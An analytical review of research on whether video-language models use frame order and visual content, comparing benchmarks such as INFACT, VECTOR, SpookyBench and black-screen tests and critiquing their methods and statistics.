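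Across eight kinds of edit, repetition tended to rise more when the edit made neighbouring frames less alike, with a correlation of 0.81. Eight points are too few to settle the cause, but a foreign frame does introduce an abrupt change of scene, unlike a blurred one. Deleting frames seems to work differently. It raised repetition no more than sampling fewer frames at even intervals did, so at least part of its effect comes from the smaller number of frames and not from the gap.

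A model that repeats itself more hasn't necessarily understood less. On untouched NExT-QA clips, LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2's multiple-choice accuracy differed by only 3 points between clips whose descriptions repeated themselves and clips whose descriptions didn't. For a variant trained only on video, the difference was 0.2 points. Multiple-choice answers are too short to become repetitive, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not detect this kind of damage.

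## Do models notice when frames are shuffled or reversed?

On most standard benchmarks, shuffling the frames changes a model's score by only a few percent, partly because few of the questions depend on order. Models also do badly on many of the questions that do. Weaker models often can't put events in order. Stronger ones can, but they tend to answer with the order in which such events usually happen rather than the order in the video.

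Researchers have worried that video benchmarks don't need video since at least 2022, when Lei, Berg and Bansal tested single-frame baselines. Sethuraman and colleagues cite that work for the finding that one sampled frame is often sufficient.

### Shuffling on standard benchmarks

Feng and colleagues shuffled the sampled frames twice for several quite different models, and all of them scored about the same as with the frames in order. With shuffled frames, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on EgoSchema, a test with first-person footage, and GPT-4o did better on NExT-QA. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-OneVision received 64 frames per clip, or 128 for the longest Video-MME clips. PLLaVA received 16, and SlowFast-LLaVA received 10 in fine detail and 50 in coarse detail.

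*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, with 32 frames per clip by default. Both kept over 82% of their original accuracy on each of the nine benchmarks. The table gives the share kept on eight of them.

| Benchmark | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 104% | 101% |
| VideoVista | 100% | 100% |
| EgoSchema | 99% | 99% |
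| MVBench | 99% | 96% |
| TemporalBench | 97% | 96% |
| MLVU | 97% | 96% |
| TempCompass | 86% | 86% |
| TVBench | 84% | 83% |

Shuffling hurts the models more in the last two rows than "over 82%" suggests. The 7B model scores 45.3% on TVBench, so keeping 84% of that leaves about 37.9%. Even if guessing earned only 25%, the model would have lost over a third of its lead over guessing. As noted earlier, TempCompass and TVBench depend more on order than many benchmarks do, so these models react to shuffling when a task depends on order. The larger model kept slightly less of its accuracy on seven of the eight benchmarks, which may mean it uses order a little more, but the differences are 3 points at most.

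### How many of the questions need order?

Feng and colleagues' sorting method, described earlier for Video-MME, gives the following shares for all seven of their benchmarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the sorting.

| Benchmark | Answerable from text | Order not needed | Temporal | Unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 35% | 38% | 9% | 19% |
| EgoSchema | 27% | 36% | 9% | 28% |
| Video-MME | 31% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
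| Perception Test | 19% | 33% | 16% | 32% |
| LongVideoBench | 27% | 23% | 18% | 32% |
| MLVU | 29% | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| LVBench | 9% | 21% | 23% | 47% |

Removing the questions that both models could answer from text or from shuffled frames leaves 28% of NExT-QA and 70% of LVBench. Most of the remaining questions have not been categorized. Some were too hard for both models, and some may need the soundtrack. Others may not need frame order, because the remainder also includes questions that only one of the two models could answer, whether or not the frames were shuffled.

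A question can end up in the temporal group just because a model's answer happened to change. The benchmark totals suggest this was common. On Video-MME, the right answers lost in this group were worth at least 3.4 points, averaged across models and shuffles. Yet the total scores barely changed, so the models must have gained nearly as many right answers on other questions. Shuffling adds no evidence about the video, so those gains were probably due to chance, and many of the losses may have been too.

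This also affects how to read the scores of other models on the sorted questions. On Video-MME, three 72-billion-parameter models (Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-Video) scored 86 to 89% on the questions that don't need order and only 50 to 53% on the temporal ones. A gap would appear even if order had nothing to do with it, because the first group contains only easy questions, which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got right every time, while the second contains only questions that at least one of them sometimes got wrong. Shuffling the frames for the three tested models as well, on the temporal questions alone, would be a better check for a weakness with time.

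### Facial expressions: other models do react

If specialised models lose accuracy on the same shuffled clips, the order of the frames may carry useful information that the general models ignore. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on two sets of face clips, MAFW (11 emotions) and DFEW (seven emotions). The test used the same number of clips for each emotion, and the scores are F1 averaged over the emotions.

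| Model | MAFW, in order | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, in order | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

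The two specialised video classifiers lost 15 to 16% of their scores. Most of the vision-language models lost less than 5%, and some gained slightly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that vision-language models treat a clip as a "bag of frames".

The result supports that conclusion but has other possible explanations. The specialised models were trained on emotion clips with the frames in order, so shuffled clips were unlike their training data. The jumpy motion may have hurt their performance even if they didn't rely on frame order as such. EmotionQwen, a vision-language model designed for emotions, is a partial control for this, and it lost only about 2%.

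Sampling could also explain part of the difference. The fleeting expressions that the study considers most informative last a quarter to half a second. At one frame per second, the baseline rate elsewhere in the study, a model gets at most one frame of such an expression. The input then doesn't show whether the face tightened and then relaxed, so it contains little information about order for the model to ignore.

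A model can also score well on DFEW without seeing the frames in order. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.58 on shuffled clips, slightly higher than either specialised model scored on clips in the correct order.

### Can models put events in order when they have to?

A better test of whether models can use order has no other clues to the answer. For their benchmark VECTOR, Ahn and colleagues joined short clips of unrelated actions, so a video might show someone swimming, then someone eating spaghetti. A model can't work out from general knowledge which comes first. It gets a list of 20 possible actions and has to name the ones in the video in the order they appear.

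The table shows three scores for videos of four and eight actions. "All correct" requires the whole list to be right. "Named" is the share of the actions that the model listed, in any order. "In order" is the largest share that remains after deleting items from the model's list until the rest are in the right order.

| | Actions | All correct | Named | In order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
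| GPT-4o | 4 | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4 | 23% | 81% | 73% |
| People | 8 | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 52% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 59% | 88% | 87% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8 | 0.3% | 80% | 58% |

GPT-4o fell from 80% to 52% mainly because it missed or misidentified actions, as the other columns show. It put nearly all the actions it named in the right order, but with eight actions, one missing or misidentified action is enough to make the whole list wrong. So GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could use frame order quite well when the events were distinct.

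LLaVA-OneVision-7B named about 80% of the actions in the longer videos but got only 58% in order. It still did better than random ordering on the four-action videos, getting 73% in order without naming every action. A model that named every action and listed them at random would average about 60%. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 120,000 event-by-event video descriptions and had it describe each video before answering. That raised its all-correct score on four actions from 23% to 42%, so its weakness with order comes at least partly from training.

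Even the stronger models struggled when the task combined order with counting. In one version, two actions alternate until a third interrupts the pattern, and the model has to say where the interruption occurs. On the shorter videos, people got 80% right, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 18% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random guessing would get 14%.

### When the video contradicts the usual order

A model that can follow the order of events in a video may still fail to do so when it has a strong expectation about that order. Ahn and colleagues took instructional and everyday videos with three to six described events and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the descriptions. Then they rearranged the events in the videos and asked again. In one example, people arrange stones, light pine needles and look at the ashes. GPT-4o sorted these events correctly, but it gave the same answer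 when the video was rearranged to show the ashes first and the stones last.

GPT-4o sorted 41% of the original videos from one dataset correctly, but only 2% of the rearranged ones. The other two models' scores fell from 38% and 33% to between 2% and 3%. To find out why, Ahn and colleagues looked at the videos that a model got right before the change and wrong after it. Across the three models and two datasets, the models gave exactly the same list both times for 78% to 93% of these videos, so they were mostly repeating the plausible order.

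This also casts doubt on the 41%. Stones, fire and ashes are easy to put in order without a video, so GPT-4o may have used the footage very little even when it was right. Asking GPT-4o to order the descriptions without any video would show how much the original video helped.

Sethuraman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rearranged the steps in cooking videos. Each question asked for the first step, the last step or the whole order, and one of the four options was a wrong answer based on the original recipe. People got 95% right. GPT-5-nano got 25%, the same as guessing, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 16%, which is worse than guessing because it favoured the usual order. Not all models fail this way, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69%.

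The reversed videos test the same thing with physical processes. In a reversed clip of a burning candle, the wax builds back up, but the model described a candle melting normally. In another, water flows the wrong way between two containers, and neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reported anything odd.

These are single examples. The published scores for spotting oddities combine several changes to a clip's timing, such as shuffled stretches, cuts and mixed scenes, so they can't show how often models miss reversals.

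| | Changes to the picture | Changes to the timing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 79% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68% | 3% |

The changes to the picture were inserted objects, colour shifts and noise. Scaling Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its score on these changes from 19% to 56%, but its score on timing changes stayed at 3%. The test was lenient for shuffled and cut clips, since one question asked directly about reverse motion, shuffled frames and abrupt cuts, and a partly correct answer counted in full. Sparse sampling can hide a cut, but it doesn't explain missing a five-second stretch of shuffled frames.

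Models sometimes notice a reversal. In Rahman's experiments, described at the start, Qwen3-VL reported the reversed event. The difference may be that many changes are about as plausible backwards as forwards, whereas a burning candle never gets longer. Yang and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-8B reacted more to reordering when the question depended on order. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may score differently.

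### Content that is visible only through motion

The tests so far use frames in which people and objects are easy to recognise. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a benchmark of 451 clips in which every frame looks like random black and white speckles. A word or shape appears only when the clip plays, because the speckles inside it move in the opposite direction to those outside.

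Let $M(x,y)$ be 1 inside the hidden shape and 0 outside, and let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be two fixed patterns of random speckles of height $h$. The brightness of a pixel at time $t$ is

$$F_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} N_1(x,\ (y+vt) \bmod h) & \text{if } M(x,y)=1 \\ N_2(x,\ (y-vt) \bmod h) & \text{if } M(x,y)=0 \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the speed. Any single frame is a patch of one random pattern inside another, with no visible edge between them.

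People identified the content in 98% of the clips. All 29 models scored 0%, including GPT-4o and the newest ones tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking the models to reason step by step about changes between frames didn't help. Qwen models tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the clip contained.

Part of the problem could be that models receive too few frames. People's accuracy on this task fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and 0% at 1. The clips last 7.1 seconds on average, so a model that samples 32 frames gets about 4.5 per second, a rate at which people would fail most of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing four models that scored 0% at every rate from 1 to 30 frames per second. In their slides for a 2026 conference, they add that using clips at 60 frames per second made no difference. This is good evidence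 if the models processed all those frames rather than dropping some first.

Two models fine-tuned on 400 of these clips still scored 0% on the rest. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' design prevents them from seeing such content. But 400 clips are very few for learning a new kind of perception, so the result is weak evidence about what more training could achieve.

Upadhyay and colleagues used a standard algorithm to calculate how the speckles moved between frames, then drew the boundaries between regions of different motion onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59% and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 52%. The models could recognise the words and shapes once the algorithm had compared the frames pixel by pixel for them. On moving scenes, both models stayed below 4%, probably because the calculated boundaries were too broken up to interpret.

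GPT-4o's 0% on SpookyBench is consistent with its 80% on VECTOR because the two benchmarks test different abilities. To put swimming before spaghetti on VECTOR, a model has to recognise each frame and keep track of which came first. SpookyBench requires it to track the movement of tiny speckles between neighbouring frames. An encoder that turns each frame into a description of its content is unlikely to preserve the position of every speckle.

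### Where does the information about order get lost?

Sethuraman and colleagues looked for the stage at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses information about whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to predict the clip's direction from the model's internal vectors. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Stage | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73% |
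| Connector to the language model | 71% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 68% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53% |

They interpret this as the encoder registering the direction and the language model later overriding it with learned expectations about what usually happens. The first half of that claim is doubtful. The encoder probe received the features of all the frame pairs, joined in playing order, so the probe itself could have learned to compare the first pair with the last, even if the encoder had processed every pair separately. The encoder may well have done so, since the same study found no attention between pairs in it. If so, the 73% shows only that the frames contain enough information to work out the direction.

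The fall inside the language model is better evidence, because all four of those probes read the same token, the last one from the video. By layer 9 the model has evidently compared the frames to some extent, but by layer 18 the result is no longer readable from that token. It might have moved to other tokens or taken a form that a linear probe can't detect. In Rahman's results for Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, by contrast, frame order became readable only in the middle layers. The models and methods differ, so it is too early to name one layer or stage where Video-LLMs in general lose order.

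The encoder's training also affects how much information about frame order it can pass on. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared four video encoders of equal size, with no language model attached. They kept each encoder fixed and trained the same small classifier on top to name the actions in Something-Something V2. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 had learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAEv2 by filling in missing pixels, and VideoPrism by both matching videos to text and predicting hidden parts.

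To measure how well the encoders register a reversed clip, Alrasheed and colleagues multiply two numbers: the share of changed answers that land on an opposite action, $r$, and how far the reversal moves the encoder's features,

$$\text{score} = r \times (1 - \cos),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the features of the normal and the reversed clip. On a second dataset, of kitchen activities, 77% of V-JEPA 2's changed answers were opposites and the similarity was 0.37, which gives a score of 0.49. VideoMAEv2 scored 0.27 and VideoPrism 0.06. On Something-Something V2, the V-JEPA models again scored more than twice as high as VideoMAEv2 and about nine times as high as VideoPrism.

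More training data doesn't seem to explain the difference. An earlier V-JEPA model, trained on about one eleventh as many clips as V-JEPA 2, was just as sensitive to reversal. VideoPrism was trained on the largest collection and was the least sensitive. When a single frame was repeated for the whole clip, VideoPrism's features had a similarity of 0.86 to those of the real video, compared with 0.34 for V-JEPA 2. A language model given features like VideoPrism's would have little information about frame order.

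Alrasheed and colleagues also compared shuffling whole segments of a clip, which keeps neighbouring frames together, with shuffling all the frames at random. For every encoder, shuffling only the segments caused most of the change in the features that full shuffling did. They conclude that the order of segments is the main temporal cue.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the study measured the second kind of damage only by what it added to the first. The features may already have moved so far that further shuffling could not move them much more. Changes in features are also a poor guide to accuracy. In the same study, heavy masking barely moved VideoPrism's features, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%. The accuracy results even suggest the opposite conclusion. All four encoders coped fairly well with shuffled segments, while interleaving frames from different parts of the clip did much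 more harm. Intact motion within each segment may matter more than the order of the segments for naming a short action such as pushing a cup.

A model that can tell the direction of familiar actions may still be poor at picking up motion in general. When Upadhyay and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 to detect whether a clip of moving speckles contained a hidden object, it did no better than chance.

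## Do models resist corruption because they are not using the video?

A model that ignored the video completely would give the same answers whether the frames were clean, blurred or shuffled, so its Resist Rate would be 1 and its Temporal Sensitivity Score would be 0. A few models partly fit this pattern, but the two that resist corruption best in the main comparison also react most to changes in frame order. Ignoring the video therefore can't be the general explanation for robustness.

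### Two scores for the same fourteen models

The main comparison is INFACT, which Yang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It measures both properties on the same 14 models. Some of its questions, called faithfulness questions, have answers that can be checked against the video. These come from the benchmarks MVBench, Video-MME and TOMATO. The rest, called factuality questions, also need outside knowledge, such as when a festival takes place or whether the steps of a repair are in a sensible order.

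Yang and colleagues gave each model 16 evenly spaced frames per clip. They damaged the clips with noise, motion blur and compression to about 15% of their original size, and reordered the frames for order-sensitive questions. The table shows the faithfulness results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Resist Rate under damage | Temporal Sensitivity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA-13B | 45.8% | 0.763 | 0.012 |
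| PLLaVA-34B | 50.5% | 0.831 | 0.072 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 46.2% | 0.785 | 0.098 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 0.764 | 0.102 |
| NVILA-8B | 53.3% | 0.820 | 0.136 |
| Tarsier-34B | 56.8% | 0.739 | 0.183 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.6% | 0.831 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.8% | 0.796 | 0.201 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.6% | 0.828 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 0.786 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.1% | 0.724 | 0.244 |
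| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 0.818 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 0.865 | 0.318 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% | 0.898 | 0.537 |

Results for PLLaVA-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B make it look plausible that models resist corruption because they are not using the video. PLLaVA-34B keeps 83% of its right answers when the video is damaged and changes only 7% of them when the frame order is disrupted. Qwen2.5-VL-7B keeps 72% and changes 24%. If this were the general pattern, the share of answers kept and the share changed would be clearly negatively correlated across models.

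Ignoring the video does not appear to explain why some models resist corruption. Across the twelve open models, the correlation between Resist Rate and Temporal Sensitivity Score is 0.03. InternVL3-8B has the same Resist Rate as PLLaVA-34B but more than twice its Temporal Sensitivity Score, while PLLaVA-13B scores low on both. However, the sample is small, and several of the models come from the same family. Even if the models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.59.

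Differences in general ability may also be hiding a trade-off between temporal sensitivity and resistance to damage. Among the open models, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.80 with temporal sensitivity and about 0.4 with resistance, so more accurate models tend to score higher on both. Comparing equally accurate models gives the theory a little more support. NVILA-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are almost equally accurate on clean video, but NVILA-8B resists damage better and reacts less to frame order. Adjusting for accuracy across all twelve models lowers the correlation between sensitivity and resistance to about −0.5, but with so few models, a value that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in eight.

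However, the two proprietary models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, have the highest scores in both columns, and adding them raises the correlation to 0.59. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can resist damage well and still react to order. Gemini 3 Flash changed only 10% of its right answers when the picture was damaged but 54% when order was disrupted, twice the share of the best open model.

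### Ignoring order is not ignoring the picture

The open models aren't very robust to corruption. In nine of the twelve, damaging the picture changed a larger share of right answers than shuffling or reversing the frames did. PLLaVA-13B lost 24% of its right answers to damage and about 1% to disrupted order. The two kinds of share come from different sets of questions, so they are only roughly comparable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 36% to motion blur alone. A model that loses a quarter of its right answers when the frames get worse must be using the frames.

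Noise, blur and compression hardly affected people's answers. In the human audit mentioned earlier, nearly all clips damaged in these ways remained answerable, and for those, the majority answer matched the original at least 99.5% of the time. Most of the models' drop in accuracy therefore came on clips where the needed information was still visible, though some of the drop may be ordinary instability in their answers.

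A test with subtitles also shows that PLLaVA-34B, the model most likely to be ignoring the video, uses the frames. Yang and colleagues overlaid subtitles on parts of each clip. Most were irrelevant, but about one in five was a misleading statement written to contradict the right answer. PLLaVA-34B's Resist Rate was 0.618 with the subtitles, compared with 0.831 under ordinary damage. The model had to process the frames to be affected by text in them, though it seems to ignore their order.

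Captions did more harm than the average of the three kinds of damage in every model except Gemini 3 Flash, but that doesn't mean all misleading text is worse than blur. On the faithfulness questions, eight of the 14 models had a higher average Resist Rate under corrupted evidence than under visual damage, although Yang and colleagues conclude that corrupted evidence generally hurts more. The corrupted-evidence average includes garbled subtitles, which hardly affected most models.

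Weaker models owe a larger share of their scores to guessing than stronger models do. Given only the text of the faithfulness questions, all 14 models scored between 26% and 31%. PLLaVA-34B's text-only score is 57% of its score on clean video, so it could in principle keep more than half of its right answers without any video. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share is 38%. The difference between their Resist Rates, 0.831 and 0.898, therefore understates how much better Gemini 3 Flash reads damaged video.

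### How far can INFACT be trusted?

In the control described earlier, Yang and colleagues reordered the frames for questions that don't depend on order. Seven open models changed 4.5 to 9% of their right answers on those questions, compared with 14 to 28% on order-sensitive ones. This difference supports the temporal scores and shows that the seven models use order to some extent. PLLaVA-34B's 7% falls within the control range, so it could just be a general reaction to disrupted input, and the 10% of ShareGPT4Video-8B and VideoLLaMA2-7B is barely above that range. However, the control didn't include any of these three models.

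The control must also have used a different sample from the main results. Tarsier-34B has a temporal score of 21.5% in the control, but its main scores are 18.3% on faithfulness and 0% on factuality, and an average of those two can't exceed 18.3%.

The factuality results need more caution. Eight open models have a Temporal Sensitivity Score of exactly zero on factuality, for both shuffling and reversal. Yang and colleagues call this "temporal inertia". But the order-sensitive factuality questions are yes-or-no questions about whether the steps of a procedure are in a logical order. A model that always answers "yes" will be right on every correctly ordered clip, and it will score zero because its answer never changes, whether or not it can perceive order.

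That would explain why the figures are exactly zero. InternVL3.5-8B changed 21% of its right answers on the order-sensitive faithfulness questions and 5.5% on questions where order didn't matter, so it is odd that it changed none here. Counting how often each model answered "yes" would settle the question.

Yang and colleagues made the "no" examples by shuffling the steps of real procedures. Shuffling the frames of these clips leaves the steps out of order, so "no" is still the right answer. A temporal test that includes these clips therefore penalises models for answering correctly.

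The compression scores also appear to contain an error. For all 14 models, the Resist Rate under compression is identical to three decimal places on the faithfulness and factuality questions. Either Yang and colleagues pooled the two sets or they copied one column into both tables. The main finding doesn't depend on the compression scores, since using only noise and blur changes the correlation over the open models from 0.03 to −0.04.

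The paper reports a correlation of 0.978 between clean accuracy and an average of the reliability scores, and the models' rankings on the two measures agree almost as closely (0.969). Its abstract nevertheless says that higher clean accuracy does not reliably translate into higher reliability, and models with similar accuracy can indeed differ, as NVILA-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B do. Much of the correlation probably comes from the temporal scores, which vary far more between models than the Resist Rates and so have the most influence on the average.

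Giving the models more frames did not consistently help. On a sample of 500 videos, accuracy had nearly levelled off by 16 frames. Between 8 and 32 frames, the Resist Rates changed only modestly and temporal sensitivity did not rise steadily. Too few frames may still be a problem for very brief events, but adding a modest number of frames doesn't seem to make a model use their order.

### What is left on a black screen?

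INFACT's temporal scores show whether a model uses order, but not how much it uses the video as a whole. Lee measures that with the Visual Dependency Gap (VDG). For each question $q$,

$$\mathrm{VDG}(q) = \mathbf{1}[\text{right with the video}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{right with a black screen}].$$

Each question scores 1 if the model is right only with the video, 0 if the video makes no difference to whether it is right, and −1 if it is right only with a black screen. The average over all questions is accuracy with the video minus accuracy with a black screen.

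Lee measured this for 20 models on 600 Video-MME questions. Lee also tested 16 of them with one frame repeated for the whole clip and, separately, with the usual frames in random order, which shows where the gain comes from. The table includes five of the 16.

| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled | Original | VDG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 32.6 |
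| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 63.0% | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 28.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% | 10.7 |

Most of these models gain a lot from the video, mainly from seeing several different frames. LLaVA-Video-7B gains 9 points from the first frame, 18.5 from the other frames and only 1 from seeing them in order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has nearly the same accuracy and VDG but gains almost 6 points from order, so a high VDG is weak evidence that a model uses order.

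Lee's conclusion that order contributes almost nothing in any of the 16 models is fair for most of them, but not for the best Qwen2.5-VL models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 7.8 points higher with frames in order than with frames shuffled. If shuffling changed whether the answer was right on one question in six, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points on 600 questions. The largest possible gain was also limited. If 14% of Video-MME questions are temporal, as Feng and colleagues estimated, a model that used order perfectly on those questions and guessed without it would gain only about 10 points.

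The sampling was also sparse, at one frame every four seconds and no more than 32 frames per clip. Lee did test higher rates, up to 24 frames per second, and found that the gap between video and black screen on temporal questions didn't grow steadily as the rate rose. But those tests didn't include shuffled frames, so they can't show whether order matters more when the frames are closer together.

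The black-screen results also help explain why Resist Rates are high on standard benchmarks. With the video, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 58.6% of Video-MME questions correctly. When a black screen replaced the video, it still got 52% of those questions right (30.3% of all questions). LLaVA-Video-7B and InternVL2-8B kept 49% and 47% of their correct answers. Even extreme blur is therefore unlikely to push these models' Resist Rates much below one half.

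Lee also argues that accuracy and dependence on video are separate properties. The main evidence is that InternVL2-8B scored 74% on MVBench and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 67% with the video, but their scores were statistically indistinguishable with a black screen. It seems to me that this shows the two properties are related, since the more accurate model appears to have gained more from the video.

 If two models do equally well without the video and one does better with it, the better one is getting more from the video.

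The wider results are consistent with this. Lee describes accuracy and VDG as weakly correlated, but the published scores for the 20 models have a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because VDG is accuracy minus a black-screen score that varies less than accuracy does. Still, the more accurate of the 20 models generally depend more on the video, much as the more accurate models in INFACT react more to frame order.

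Two of the 20 models show how a model could seem robust by ignoring the video. InternVL2.5-78B scored about 45% whether it received the full video, shuffled frames, a single frame or a black screen, so it would be nearly perfect by any measure of robustness. InternVL2-76B scored 31% with the video and 36% without it. Lee ran both in compressed 4-bit form and suspects that this damaged their visual processing, since the much smaller InternVL2-2B scored 51%. The copies were probably broken, in which case their scores are not evidence about the original models. The correlation between accuracy and VDG is still about 0.85 without these two models.

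Qwen3-VL-8B is harder to judge because the results conflict. Lee interprets its VDG of only 10.7 points as a step backwards from Qwen2.5-VL. In INFACT, however, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26 points higher with the video than from text alone, compared with 25 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it was almost as sensitive to disrupted order as the older model. The low VDG may reflect Lee's questions or settings more than the model.

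### When the wording matters more than the video

The idea that Video-LLMs are stable for the wrong reasons goes back at least to Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoQA in the Era of LLMs*. When they shuffled the frames, few answers changed, and there was little or no effect on accuracy. When they rewrote the wrong answer options but kept the video, the question and the right answer the same, 21 to 37% of answers changed, and the accuracy of almost all the models fell by 10 to 20%. Xiao and colleagues call the models "overly robust" to changes in the video.

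The comparison is not entirely fair. The new wrong options were more tempting because they mentioned objects from the video or words from the question, whereas shuffling removes nothing that most NExT-QA questions need. People might also have made more mistakes on the edited questions, but Xiao and colleagues don't report a human score for them. Rephrasing the question is a fairer test because it leaves the meaning unchanged. It also lowered the scores of almost all the models, especially when they had to answer without options.

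Shuffling the frames made little difference even on about 1,000 questions with words such as "before" and "after". But a model may be able to answer such questions without knowing the order of events. If a woman picks up a box and then pats a dog, and only one option mentions a dog, a model can answer "What did she do after picking up the box?" from a single frame. When Xiao and colleagues wrote options that described the same events in different orders, most models' accuracy fell by more than 30%.

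Other results from the study show that the models used the video, though often as a shortcut. A model called SeViLA got about 60% of the NExT-QA questions right when given only the video and the five answer options, without the question. It could often pick the option that best matched what was on screen. Models also did nearly as well with irrelevant parts of a clip as with the part that contained the answer. Such a model can keep its score without the frames that contain the answer, because any frame showing the right people and objects is enough.

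Versions without video kept more than 70% of the normal accuracy. For the specialised models, however, Xiao and colleagues trained separate versions on questions and answers alone, so their accuracy measures how much a model can learn to guess, which may be more than the original model was guessing.

GPT-4o was an exception in 2024, much as Gemini 3 Flash is in INFACT. GPT-4o changed its answers four to five times as often as the other models when the frames were shuffled, and it did best on the questions about order. Most of those other models are now several generations old.

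A model can also use the video in one situation and disregard it in another. Sethuraman and colleagues gave models blank ten-second videos with questions about cooking steps, where the right response was to say that the video didn't show the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 9% of the time. Yet it answered correctly on most of the rearranged cooking videos described earlier, so it was clearly using the footage when there was some. So even if a model scores well on a black screen by guessing, it may not be guessing when it has a real video.

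The wording of the prompt can also affect how much a model relies on the video. When the prompt contained a false claim from a supposed video expert, people rejected the claim 90% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 39%. Sethuraman and colleagues found that, in the Qwen models whose workings they could inspect, a confident claim made the output almost the same for a real video as for random noise. Such a prompt would make a model appear extremely robust to corruption.

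### Is it the model or the question?

Whether a model uses the video may depend partly on the question, and research on still images supports this. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the picture that each question was about. Across six models and three benchmarks, the models' predictions barely changed on 40 to 97% of the examples. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same examples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

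On those examples, a simple classifier could detect blur from the vision encoder's output with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the model's top answer changed only 2 to 11% of the time. Zhang interprets this as a gap between what the encoder captures and what the language model uses. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Zhang selected these examples for their stable predictions, and detecting blur is much easier than recovering the detail a question asks about.

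Video models agree less on which individual questions need the video. In Lee's study, three models each needed the video for about 28 to 35% of the Video-MME questions, but only 10% of the questions required it for all three. The type of question better predicts how much the video helps. For the same three models, the video added about 40 points on questions about attributes such as colour, but less than 10 on temporal reasoning. This also varies by model, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 22.5 points on temporal reasoning.

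In specialised areas, video can lower a model's accuracy. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, an audit of four traffic benchmarks, found that several recent open models did about as well without the video, and sometimes better. On one benchmark, MM-AU, removing the video consistently raised accuracy and adding frames lowered it. A corruption test on MM-AU would make these models look robust, and heavy corruption might improve their scores.

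### Which models fit the explanation?

Among the working models, Nemotron Nano 12B fits this explanation most clearly. In Lee's audit, it scored 44.0% with the video and 41.5% with a black screen, a difference of only 2.5 points, so it has almost nothing to lose from corruption on those questions. The open models in the traffic audit fit the explanation for the same reason, at least on traffic questions.

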